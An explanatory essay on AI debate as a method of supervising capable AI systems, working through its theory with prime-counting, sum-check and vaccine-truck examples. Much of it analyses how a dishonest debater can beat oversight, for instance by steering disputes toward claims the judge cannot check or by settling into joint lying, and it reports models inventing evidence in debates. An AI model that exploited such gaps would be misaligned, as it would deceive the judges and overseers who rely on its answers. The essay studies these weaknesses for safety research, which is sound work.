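# AI debate when the judge cannot check the facts

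## What is AI debate, and what does it promise?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for their supervisors to check. Two systems, the debaters, argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* as a training method in which each debater is rewarded for winning, in the hope that telling the truth is the best way to win.

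Developers already train language models on human judgement by having people rate answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can recognise a good answer. Irving and colleagues point out that people can demonstrate easy tasks, and that they can recognise success on some tasks they could never do themselves, such as making a robot do a backflip. Other answers have flaws too subtle for a rater to notice. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts a law or a contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so an expert would have to read every line, and no developer can afford that for each training example. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and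 colleagues (2025) expect it to get worse as the gap between system and overseer widens, and they plan to use AI systems for part of the oversight.

The board game Go illustrates why two systems might help where one does not. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program of superhuman strength, is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play its best reply, the first can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score.

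### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

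Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The debaters choose what to defend, so neither has to lie, although experimenters often assign one of them the false answer to see whether it can win. The debate is mostly for training. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without running the rest of the debate.

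The zero-sum payoff matters because, if both debaters were rewarded for seeming honest, they could settle on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded. The debaters also have to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. In principle, having a model debate a copy of itself ensures this. But *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which develops proof methods for a single AI system, cautions that it may be unrealistic to assume that the debaters are equally able or that one of them is truthful.

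The hopes for debate all rest on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. The claim is plausible because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency.

Irving and colleagues also tested debate informally, with people as the two debaters and the judge. The debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge did not. Each debater could talk freely and reveal a single pixel to the judge. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, the liar has to call it something else, perhaps a blade of grass, and the honest player then asks why there is no green above or below it. The honest player usually won. But they give no counts, and every lie risked being exposed by a revealed pixel, so this is weak evidence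 that debate works when nobody can reveal any of the facts.

If the central claim holds, training should settle near a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater gains by changing only its own play, and both should tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If the claim fails for some kind of question, the same training rewards lies that fool the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

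The UK government's AI Security Institute has since made the promise more ambitious and more conditional. Its *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that debate could solve "outer alignment", the problem of finding a training signal that rewards what the designers actually want. This would also require guarantees that training explores enough of the model's possible behaviour, a remedy for arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate, and good human input. A judge without the facts may be unable to give that input.

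### One line of argument through a large tree

Irving and colleagues use the question "Where should I go on vacation?" to show how a debate can stay short. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would let him win. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns because they see nothing more they could say to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a bad signal for stopping, because a confident judge would have ended the debate after "Bali", before thinking of the passport, or after the passport objection, before learning about the expedited service.

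The debate leaves out many relevant facts, such as Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers, and Hawaii being both warm and in the United States. The complete argument is a tree in which every claim branches into possible objections and every objection into possible replies. With ten options at each turn, six turns allow a million different debates, and the judge reads only one. That debate is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their strongest option at every turn. If they do, an objection that nobody raised was probably not worth making.

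Debate also needs a strict rule against changing answers. Suppose Alice had replied to her opponent's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!" She should lose, even if Hawaii is the best destination, because Bali was enough to counter her original choice. This rule would be absurd in an ordinary conversation about a holiday, but it makes sense in training, because a debater that can switch freely has no reason to open with its best answer. In theory, with ideal debaters, a judge limited to fast computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to lie well beyond what such a judge could solve alone.

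The holiday question is easier than it looks in one respect, because the exchange comes down to how long it takes to get a passport, and the judge can ring the passport office to check.

### Soundness, completeness, leaf claims and oracles

Theorists who study debate borrow their standards from interactive proofs, the branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In debate, the judge is the verifier. Completeness means that, with high probability, a true claim wins against any opponent if it is defended honestly, and soundness means that, with high probability, a false claim loses against an honest opponent.

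Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this precisely for yes-or-no questions, where one debater argues yes and the other argues no. They fix two numbers, *c* above one half and *s* below it.

- **Completeness:** if the correct answer is yes, the honest debater gets the judge to say yes with probability at least *c*, whatever the opponent does.
- **Soundness:** if the correct answer is no, the honest debater keeps the probability that the judge says yes down to *s* or less, whatever the opponent does.

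The values of *c* and *s* need not be close to 1 and 0, because the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. If *c* is 2/3 and *s* is 1/3, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is wrong less than one time in a thousand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the liar use unlimited computing power, while the honest debater can use not much more than it takes to answer the question. These terms favor the liar, as they should in a safety analysis. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves both properties for a newer protocol and explains that they make honesty the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the other side does.

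In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, Bob picks one to dispute, Alice splits that one, and after a set number of rounds a human rules directly on the sub-claim that remains. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post that extends the work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, describes this process as following one path down a tree towards leaves that a human can judge. A leaf claim is the last and smallest claim in a dispute, which the judge must settle without further help. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes it as "simple enough for direct judging".

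To settle a leaf claim, the judge consults an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Theorists use an oracle because nobody can write human judgement down as a formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' oracle covers human judgement as well as search results, camera or sensor readings, and the output of other software. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses the same list.

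The debaters can also consult the oracle, which for them means using what they learned in training to predict how a human would answer. Only the judge's own questions take human time, and the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit those to a fixed number, however long the disputed reasoning is. In the mathematics, a human opinion and a thermometer reading are both answers that arrive one step after the question, but a real judge may not have the thermometer.

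### Missing reasoning and missing information

A judge can fail to settle a claim for two reasons. The reasoning may be too long or too hard, even when all the information needed is available, or the judge may lack a fact that reasoning alone cannot supply.

Debate was designed for cases where the judge lacks the reasoning behind an answer. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob defends the lemma. They argue until they disagree only about a single inference, for instance that if every forgetful functor has only one left adjoint, then the free functor, being such an adjoint, is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that this follows. Irving and colleagues admit that the procedure may make readers uneasy, and they leave open whether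 people are good at judging this way. But the judge has everything needed to check the last step.

In mathematics, when a judge doesn't know a fact, a debater can usually prove it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training models through debate with an AI judge, includes the judge's instructions. Debaters may use standard undergraduate facts freely, but the judge must mark a solution wrong if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the theorem might not exist. This rule is harsh but workable, since a debater who cites a real theorem could in principle prove it. A debater cannot prove an empirical fact, such as last Tuesday's weather, from first principles.

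Debate experiments often give the debaters information the judge lacks, as a stand-in for better reasoning. Irving and colleagues did this in 2018 because few systems could then reason better than a human judge. Their judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar, each committed in advance to a digit, took turns choosing them. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not forge one. Irving and colleagues say debate works only under that condition, and that arguing over a coin flip, for example, is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

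Later work separates the two gaps more carefully. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) distinguishes questions about an article that only the debaters can read from questions with no article, where the debaters' advantage is skill and reasoning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that are simple in structure but unfamiliar in content, such as whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, set a record of 59 megajoules. Most lay judges don't know the answers, but they could find them in a minute with a search engine, so this gap is much milder than one that no search could close.

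Theorists have paid less attention to facts the judge cannot check. Holland and colleagues observe that the theory has mostly dealt with gaps in computing resources. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* comes closer, with a model in which the judge's oracle may answer "I don't know" to a question the debaters can answer. But the model still assumes that a program can break whatever the debaters know into a longer series of steps that a human can judge, so the judge is missing reasoning, not facts.

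### A vaccine batch and a truck

Suppose a clinic has to decide on the question "Is this vaccine batch safe to use?" The vaccine spoils if it gets warmer than 8 °C. Alice argues that the batch is safe and Bob argues that it is not. Both know the batch's full history. The judge is the clinic's pharmacist, who knows only what she can see or look up during the debate. All three accept that the batch is safe exactly when ten sub-claims are true:

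1. The batch number on the vials matches the delivery note.
2. The expiry date has not passed.
3. The seals on the vials are intact.
4. No regulator has recalled the batch.
5. The manufacturer's sterility test found no contamination.
6. The potency test gave a result within the normal range.
7. The national laboratory approved the batch for release.
8. The factory's cold store stayed below 8 °C until loading.
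9. The truck stayed below 8 °C on the night of 3 March.
10. The clinic's refrigerator has stayed below 8 °C since delivery.

The pharmacist can settle nine of these by looking at the vials, searching the recall list, reading the test certificates and checking the temperature logs of the cold store and the refrigerator. If Bob disputes the seals, she can settle the dispute by inspecting a vial.

Bob disputes sub-claim 9, which is about the truck. He says its cooling unit failed for three hours after midnight, and Alice says it ran all night. The pharmacist did not witness the journey and has no log of it. Narrowing the dispute further, say to whether the unit was running at two in the morning, won't help her much, because she knows no more about that moment than about the rest of the night. If Bob is telling the truth and she believes Alice, people may get a spoiled vaccine. Can the honest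 debater still win when the dispute ends on a claim the judge cannot check?

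## Why do the guarantees need a last claim the judge can check?

### Counting primes with two debaters

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to explain how a debate can settle a question far too big for its judge. Suppose the question is exactly how many primes are below 2ⁿ. A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime, even one with hundreds of digits. But there are 2ⁿ numbers to test, and the best counting method they cite still takes about 2^(n/2) steps. With two debaters, the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number.

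Alice states how many primes are in the range and how many of them are in the lower half, which fixes her claim about the upper half. Bob says which half she got wrong. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and they go on until one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

There are six primes below 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven.

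| Round | Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, such as in the lower half, but then she would have had to defend another number that isn't prime. The debate takes four rounds for sixteen numbers and a thousand rounds for all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which have up to about 300 digits.

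If Alice gives the true total of six, Bob has no good move. Whichever half he disputes, she answers with the true counts, and he ends up denying that 13 is prime or claiming that 14 is.

### The induction and where the judge comes in

The argument that a lying Alice always loses to an honest Bob is an induction with three parts:

1. **Start.** Alice's total is false, so the first disputed claim is false.
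2. **Step.** If the disputed claim is false, at least one of the two smaller claims is false, because two true counts would add up to the true total. Bob knows the true counts and picks a false one.
3. **End.** The last disputed claim is therefore false, and it concerns a single number. The judge tests the number and rejects the claim.

In the first two parts, the judge only checks that Alice's halves add up. These parts trace a false large claim to a false small one, but they don't show the judge that either is false. All of Alice's splits in the table add up, such as 4 + 3 = 7 and 1 + 2 = 3. An honest Alice facing a dishonest Bob would also give splits that add up. The judge can tell whether Alice is honest only by testing the last number.

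Suppose the debate is about sixteen refrigerated trucks instead of sixteen numbers, and the question is how many of their cooling units failed last night. Alice can say seven when the truth is six, and make the same splits. If Bob makes the same choices, the debate ends on truck 15, with Alice saying that its cooling unit failed and Bob saying that it didn't. The induction still holds up to its last line, and Alice's last claim is false. But a judge who can't find out whether that unit failed knows no more about the total than she did at the start.

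This also breaks the formal guarantee. Let *q* be the probability that the judge accepts Alice's claim about truck 15 after reading the debate. If the unit did fail, completeness requires *q* to be at least *c*, which is more than one half. If it didn't, soundness requires *q* to be at most *s*, which is less than one half. But the debaters can say the same words in both cases, because each liar can copy what an honest debater would have said had the facts been different. Then *q* is the same in both cases, so it can't meet both requirements. Taking a majority over many debates doesn't help, since the debaters can repeat the same words every time.

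### What "debate = PSPACE" means

Irving and colleagues' general theorem, written DEBATE = PSPACE, is that ideal debaters let a fast judge settle any problem in PSPACE. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes qualifies because the computer can check the numbers one by one and store only the running count. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns also qualifies.

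The proof uses the fact that any problem in PSPACE can be written as a chain of the form "there is a move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a move for Alice such that...", which describes a debate. With no moves, the judge can answer only the questions she can solve alone. With one move, she can also answer those whose solutions she would recognise if shown them. Each further move adds harder questions, and a number of moves that grows with the size of the question gives all of PSPACE. However long the chain is, it ends in *H*, the judge's yes or no to the finished debate. The theorem assumes that *H* is a fast computation on what the judge has been given, so she always has what she needs to reach a verdict.

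The theorem guarantees less than it may seem to. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a blog post that ranks several oversight methods by the problems they can handle in theory, points out that the judge may be unable to verify the answer and can trust it only if she knows that the debaters play optimally. A reader of the post objected to treating complexity classes as a literal measure of human ability, since people can solve small puzzles of a type that counts as hard but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which counts as easy. Irving and colleagues also describe the comparison as an analogy.

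### A proof with one prover ends the same way

Debate isn't the only method that needs a last check. In 1992 Shamir published a proof that a single untrusted prover can also convince a fast judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, as long as the judge can toss coins that the prover doesn't see. This result is written IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. Its main tool is the sum-check protocol, in which the prover claims a value for the sum of a formula over every combination of zeros and ones. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, too many for the judge to add up.

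A two-variable formula is enough to show how it works. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 3*xy* + 2*y* + 1, with all arithmetic modulo 101, meaning we keep only the remainder after division by 101. The four values are *g*(0,0) = 1, *g*(1,0) = 1, *g*(0,1) = 3 and *g*(1,1) = 6, so the true sum is 11. The prover claims it is 12.

1. The judge asks for the sum over *y* alone, with *x* left open. The honest reply is 3*x* + 4, which gives 4 at *x* = 0 and 7 at *x* = 1, a total of 11. The prover needs a total of 12 and sends 4*x* + 4, which gives 4 and 8.
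2. The judge draws a random value for *x* between 0 and 100 and gets 5. The prover's expression gives 24 there, so the prover now has to defend the claim that *g*(5,0) + *g*(5,1) = 24. The true value is 19.
3. The judge asks for *g*(5, *y*) with *y* left open. The honest reply is 17*y* + 1. The prover sends 22*y* + 1, which gives 1 and 23, a total of 24.
4. The judge draws a random value for *y* and gets 3. The prover's expression gives 67.
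5. The judge works out *g*(5,3) herself. It is 45 + 6 + 1 = 52, and she rejects the claim.

The prover would have escaped detection if a random draw had hit a point where the false expression equals the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each draw gives the prover at most a 1 in 101 chance, or about 2% over both draws. A larger modulus makes the chance as small as the judge likes.

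If the judge stops after step 4, she has a complete and consistent proof that 11 is 12, because both of the prover's replies passed her checks on the totals. She checked each reply only against the prover's earlier claims, and she doesn't use the formula *g* until step 5. In the prime-counting debate, too, the judge looks at an actual number only at the end.

### Why one prover fails with a black box

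The judge could carry out step 5 because she had the formula and could evaluate it at (5,3), although the original question was only about zeros and ones. An oracle has no formula to evaluate. If the four values had been a person's answers to four yes-or-no questions, there would be answers for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), but no question (5,3) to ask.

So the sum-check proof doesn't work with an oracle, and Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) showed in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that for almost all oracles no other proof does either. They considered a random oracle, which is in effect an enormous table with a yes or no entry for every string of zeros and ones, each decided by a coin toss. The prover and the judge can both look up any entry, but the table has no pattern. Theorists say that a result relativises if it stays true whatever oracle everyone involved can consult.

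Chang and colleagues ask whether the number of yes entries for strings of length *n* is odd. This is a PSPACE problem, since a computer can run through the table and keep track only of whether the count so far is odd or even. But a judge with a single prover can't reliably check the answer. If *n* is 100, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, and she has time to look up perhaps a few million. If an entry she will almost certainly never look at changed from no to yes, the right answer would flip between odd and even, but she would see exactly what she saw before unless she happened to look up that entry.

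Suppose the count is odd and the prover convinces the judge of this more than two thirds of the time, the usual threshold for completeness. After the change the count is even, but a lying prover can send the same messages. The judge looks at the changed entry less than one third of the time, so she still accepts "odd" more than one third of the time. Soundness usually requires her to accept a false claim less than one third of the time, so she errs too often on at least one of the two tables.

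The argument depends on the gap between one third and two thirds. Chang and colleagues also define a looser class, IPP, in which a true claim must succeed more than half the time and a false one less than half, by any margin. Under this definition, one prover is enough for all of PSPACE with any oracle, but the margin can be so small that no realistic number of repetitions would reveal it.

### Why debate survives, and what it assumes

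Two competing debaters can settle the odd-or-even question the same way they count primes. Alice says the total is odd, and says whether the count is odd or even in each half of the table. If she is lying, she is wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half he picks, and after *n* rounds they disagree about a single entry, which the judge looks up. Bob has an incentive to lead the judge to an entry that exposes the lie, whereas in the single-prover version the judge did not know which of the 2¹⁰⁰ entries to look up.

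Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, proved that this holds for every oracle, as long as the judge reads the whole debate. Without an oracle, she needs to read only a fixed number of bits of a suitably written debate, however long it is. With a random oracle, a fixed number is not enough, and neither is a number that grows as a fixed power of the question's length. Their proof uses a table entry whose address is longer than everything the judge reads. She can't look up an entry without reading its address, so the debaters must be able to tell her exactly which entry to look up, and she must be able to read the whole address.

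All these results depend on the judge being able to query the oracle, which is easy to miss because the notation gives everyone access to it. If only the debaters can see the table, Alice and Bob can still narrow the odd-or-even question to a single entry, but the judge cannot check that entry, like the coin in the 2018 paper that nobody ever reveals. The earlier argument about truck 15 then applies, and the guarantee is gone. So debate can handle a source that nobody can see inside, provided the judge can query it. The theorems do not cover the truck's temperature log in the pharmacist's case, because only the debaters can consult it.

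### How many questions the judge has to ask

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a task that a computer could carry out in *T* steps with *S* units of memory, where some of the steps are questions to the oracle. They prove that there is a debate for this task in which the honest debater does roughly *T* log *T* work, the judge does roughly *S* log *T*, and the judge asks the oracle a fixed number of questions, however large *T* is.

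The protocol resembles prime counting, except that it halves a computation instead of a range of numbers. Alice describes the state of the computation at the halfway point. Bob says whether the mistake comes before or after it, and they repeat this on the half he chose. A task of a million steps takes twenty rounds, after which they disagree about a single step. The judge carries out that step herself, which may require one question to the oracle. The proof uses the same induction, because if Alice's final answer is false, at least one half of the work contains a mistake in each round.

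A second version avoids the dependence on memory by using cross-examination, which lets a debater or the judge question separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers. Alice writes out a record of the whole computation, Bob points to one step in it, and the judge reads only the parts of the record that step depends on. Both versions assume the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

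People's answers to the same question can vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle whose answers vary at random. One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. At each step Alice gives the probability that a person would agree, for instance 3/4 that a rater would find a serious flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. Otherwise, Bob wins. An honest debater then wins at least three times in five, and the judge can raise this by repeating the debate.

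The number of questions still doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it does depend on how sensitive the task is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If every probability in the oracle shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* times that amount. The number of questions grows with *K*². Even for *K* = 1, the constants in their proof have the judge collect about 20 million answers at the disputed step. A conclusion that depends on 1,000 separate judgements all coming out right can have a *K* of about 1,000. *K*² is then a million, so the judge would do better to check all 1,000 judgements.

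The main condition Brown-Cohen and colleagues set for their theorems is that a careful person with unlimited time could have checked the work by reading the full record. They leave open what happens when the oracle gives wrong answers to some questions. The 2023 model doesn't cover an oracle that can't answer at all.

### An oracle that can answer "I don't know"

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds this case by letting the judge's oracle answer "I don't know." The debaters have their own oracle, which agrees with every yes or no from the judge's oracle and also answers some of the questions that the judge's oracle can't. The post concedes that nothing useful is possible if the debaters' oracle can be far more powerful in arbitrary ways, so it assumes that a program can break each extra answer into a longer series of steps.

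The debate then has two levels. Alice writes out her reasoning, using answers from the debaters' oracle, and Bob points to an answer he thinks is wrong. Alice expands that answer into the longer series of steps, Bob points to one of those steps, and the judge checks it with at most one question to her own oracle. If the reasoning contains 1,000 such answers and each expands into 1,000 steps, Alice writes out about 2,000 steps instead of a million. The saving disappears if neither debater knows which of the 1,000 answers is wrong, a problem theorists call obfuscated arguments.

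The post defends its assumption with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. For example, a computation of n steps might take n² steps on a Turing machine. An AI system's work and human judgement are both computations, so a version of the AI's work in steps that people can judge should exist and be at most polynomially longer. The post acknowledges that this may still be far too long. For example, a system may have learned a shortcut from its entire training data, and the version that people could judge might be about as long as the data.

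Debaters can often support their reasoning with something the judge can check. If Alice sees at a glance that a large number isn't prime, she can give two factors, and the judge can multiply them. Debaters can do the same for many facts about the world. For example, the pharmacist can search the recall list to check whether any regulator has recalled the vaccine batch.

The thesis doesn't cover the truck, because it compares two machines working on the same input, and the pharmacist doesn't have the input. Suppose Alice has the temperature log and knows from it that the cooling unit was running at 02:00. She can break her claim into small steps: find the row for 02:00, read the temperature, and check that it is below 8 °C. The pharmacist can do the last step, since she knows that 5 is less than 8. She can't check that the row shows 5, because smaller steps can make up for a judge's limited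 reasoning ability but not for information the judge doesn't have.

The problem remains even if Alice learned the fact in training. The expanded version might end with the claim that a document in her training data contains a particular sentence about the truck. A judge with access to the data could confirm that the sentence is there, but she would still have to decide whether it was true.

### One prover and a database such as the web

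More recent work shows that a single prover can still handle some computations that use an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* starts from a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can handle every such computation. The difficult cases are those where the outcome depends on every oracle answer being correct, because the judge would then have to check them all. The paper gives methods for two kinds of problem where the judge doesn't have to do this.

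In the first, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover writes down all the questions and answers and commits to the list with a cryptographic hash, which makes later changes detectable. It then proves that the list leads to the claimed result. The judge opens a few entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle herself. Suppose the result stays the same when up to 1% of the answers are wrong. A false result then requires more than 1% of the entries to be wrong, and 500 random checks would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. The same number of checks is enough whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten billion.

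The paper argues that it is natural to require robustness when the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that flips with one mistake isn't very reliable. Where a task isn't robust, asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer helps with careless raters. It wouldn't help with the truck, since asking five pharmacists who weren't there is no better than asking one.

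In the second kind of problem, the computation can be however fragile, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial, a smooth formula of limited complexity. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial, which agrees with the database at every real entry and also has values in between. The sum-check protocol needs these values, at points like (5,3), and a black box did not provide them. If the prover's version of the answers is wrong anywhere, it differs from the true polynomial almost everywhere. The judge therefore needs only one question, because comparing the two at a random point will very probably reveal the error.

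The paper names the web as a possible database, but a value in between real entries generally depends on every entry in the database. Somebody the judge trusts would have to read the whole web and compute the extension, because an ordinary search only returns entries. The paper calls this protocol a first step, which seems fair. Both methods greatly reduce the number of questions the judge has to ask, but she must still be able to get a true answer to the few that remain.

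### 999 checkable claims out of 1,000

A judge who can check nearly every sub-claim can still be wrong about the answer, because the one she can't check may be false. In the vaccine example, the pharmacist can check nine sub-claims out of ten. Suppose the clinic finds this too low and demands more paperwork, which adds 990 sub-claims about the vials, the labels, the factory and so on, all of which she can check. She can now check 999 out of 1,000, but the batch is safe only if all 1,000 are true.

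Suppose the truck's cooling unit did fail. Alice has to defend the batch, so she lies about the truck and tells the truth about the other 999 sub-claims. Bob disputes the claim about the truck because it is her only lie. The debate ends on the same claim as it would have with ten sub-claims, so the extra sub-claims have made no difference. If Alice had put her lie in a random place, the pharmacist could have caught it 999 times out of 1,000. But training rewards Alice for winning, and she wins by putting the lie where nobody can check it.

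Random spot checks don't help either. If the pharmacist picks 500 of the 1,000 sub-claims at random, she has a one in two chance of picking the one about the truck, and she can't settle it if she does. The method for robust computations would also fail here, since one wrong answer out of 1,000 is enough to change the verdict.

The same problem arises when the claim is true. Suppose the truck stayed cold all night and the batch is fine. A dishonest Bob would lose on any of the other 999 sub-claims, so he disputes the one about the truck. The debate therefore ends on the truck whether or not the batch is safe, so the pharmacist can't infer anything from where it ended, and the debate loses completeness as well as soundness.

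The 99.9% figure is an average over all the claims in the argument, but the debaters decide which claim the judge has to rule on. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the judge can check every claim the conclusion needs. Long arguments, which are the ones people want to use debate for, are more likely to contain a claim the judge can't check. If one claim in a thousand is uncheckable and these claims are spread at random, an argument with 1,000 claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and an argument with 5,000 claims has a chance of over 99%.

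Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open the question of oracles that make mistakes. They suggest studying two cases, one where the errors fall on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size and one where they fall at random. Even with random errors, if the conclusion needs every claim and the debaters can work out where the oracle fails, they can steer the dispute to one of those places.

The example assumes that the case for the batch needs every one of its sub-claims. If the truck had carried a second, independent thermometer whose log the pharmacist could read, Alice could have relied on that log instead of the disputed one. Theorists call an argument stable if it still holds when a few of its supporting claims fail, and a stable argument avoids this problem. Otherwise, the verdict on all 1,000 sub-claims depends on the pharmacist's default rule for when Alice says the truck stayed cold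 and Bob says it didn't.

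## What happens when two debaters contradict each other on an uncheckable fact?

Alice says the truck stayed cold, Bob says it didn't, and the pharmacist can't find out who is right. Some default rules will serve her better than others, but there is a limit to how well any of them can do. The simplest case is the hidden coin in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper. The paper doesn't prove that debating the coin is useless, but the proof is short.

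### The judge can do no better than her first guess

Let *b* be the fact in dispute, with *b* = 1 for heads and *b* = 0 for tails. Alice argues for 1 and Bob argues for 0. Before the debate, the judge thinks *b* = 1 has probability π. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Each debater can make any statement, whichever way the coin landed.
- The judge sees only the statements.
- Each debater cares only about winning.

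The judge can use any rule that turns a finished debate into a verdict, or into a probability of each verdict. She may consider tone, detail, length or consistency, and she may sometimes decide at random.

1. Given her rule, Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. Their moves are statements, and the verdict decides who wins.
2. The coin doesn't affect this game. It changes neither what the debaters can say nor how the judge responds, so the game is the same after heads as after tails.
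3. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoff, a standard result that Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use to analyse debate. Call Alice's chance of winning *v*. The judge then rules "1" with probability *v* after heads, and also with probability *v* after tails.
4. She is right with probability *v* if the coin shows heads and 1 − *v* if it shows tails. Her overall accuracy is π*v* + (1 − π)(1 − *v*).

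This is a straight line in *v*, so its maximum is at one end, either π at *v* = 1 or 1 − π at *v* = 0. The judge's accuracy can't exceed the larger of π and 1 − π, which she could reach without listening to either debater by always naming the more likely side.

Suppose the coin is bent and lands heads 70% of the time. The judge's accuracy is then 0.3 + 0.4*v*, where *v* is the probability that she sides with Alice. She is right 30% of the time if she always sides with Bob, 50% if she is equally likely to side with either debater, and 70% if she always sides with Alice, which is the highest accuracy any rule can give her.

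A longer debate doesn't help, because it adds the same moves to both versions of the game. Looking for signs of lying doesn't help either. Suppose the judge notices that honest debaters tend to mention the exact time of the toss and liars don't. If she starts to reward this, liars will mention the time too, since nothing stops them. The sign is reliable only as long as it doesn't affect the verdict, and an AI system in training has many chances to learn what affects the verdict.

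Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, prove a related result about competitive debate in general. In the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, her error rate is the same as it would have been without the debate. They stress that this is a worst case, compatible with experiments in which debate helped the judge. The hidden coin is a harder case, because she does no better than her first guess in any equilibrium.

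A real judge can also do worse than this. Chen and colleagues had pairs of language models debate whether another model's answer contained a mistake. They scored the results with F2, which gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone. The transcripts contained a lot of invented evidence and overconfident claims. A judge who ignored the transcripts would have avoided that loss. But many of the false claims were about the task's own requirements, which the judge could read, so the experiment is better evidence about gullible judges than about uncheckable facts.

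### When the debaters choose their own answers

In the proof, one debater has to defend the false side, but Irving and colleagues' original design lets both give the same answer. Does this freedom solve the problem with the coin?

Suppose both debaters see the coin and name heads or tails at the same moment. If they agree, the judge accepts their answer and each gets half a win. If they disagree, she tosses a fair coin of her own to pick the winner. Each debater's expected payoff is one half whatever either of them says, so neither can gain by switching, and joint honesty and joint lying are both equilibria. The judge is always right if both are honest and always wrong if both lie.

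Training on wins gives the debaters no reason to prefer honesty to dishonesty, so it won't make honest debaters dishonest or dishonest ones honest. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024), a paper in economic theory, makes the general point that a speaker whose payoff doesn't depend on the facts can always do as well by ignoring them and sending the same messages in the same proportions. But even a slight dependence on the facts can change this. Suppose each debater dislikes lying as much as a five-percentage-point drop in its chance of winning. Under the fair-coin rule, honesty is then strictly best for both.

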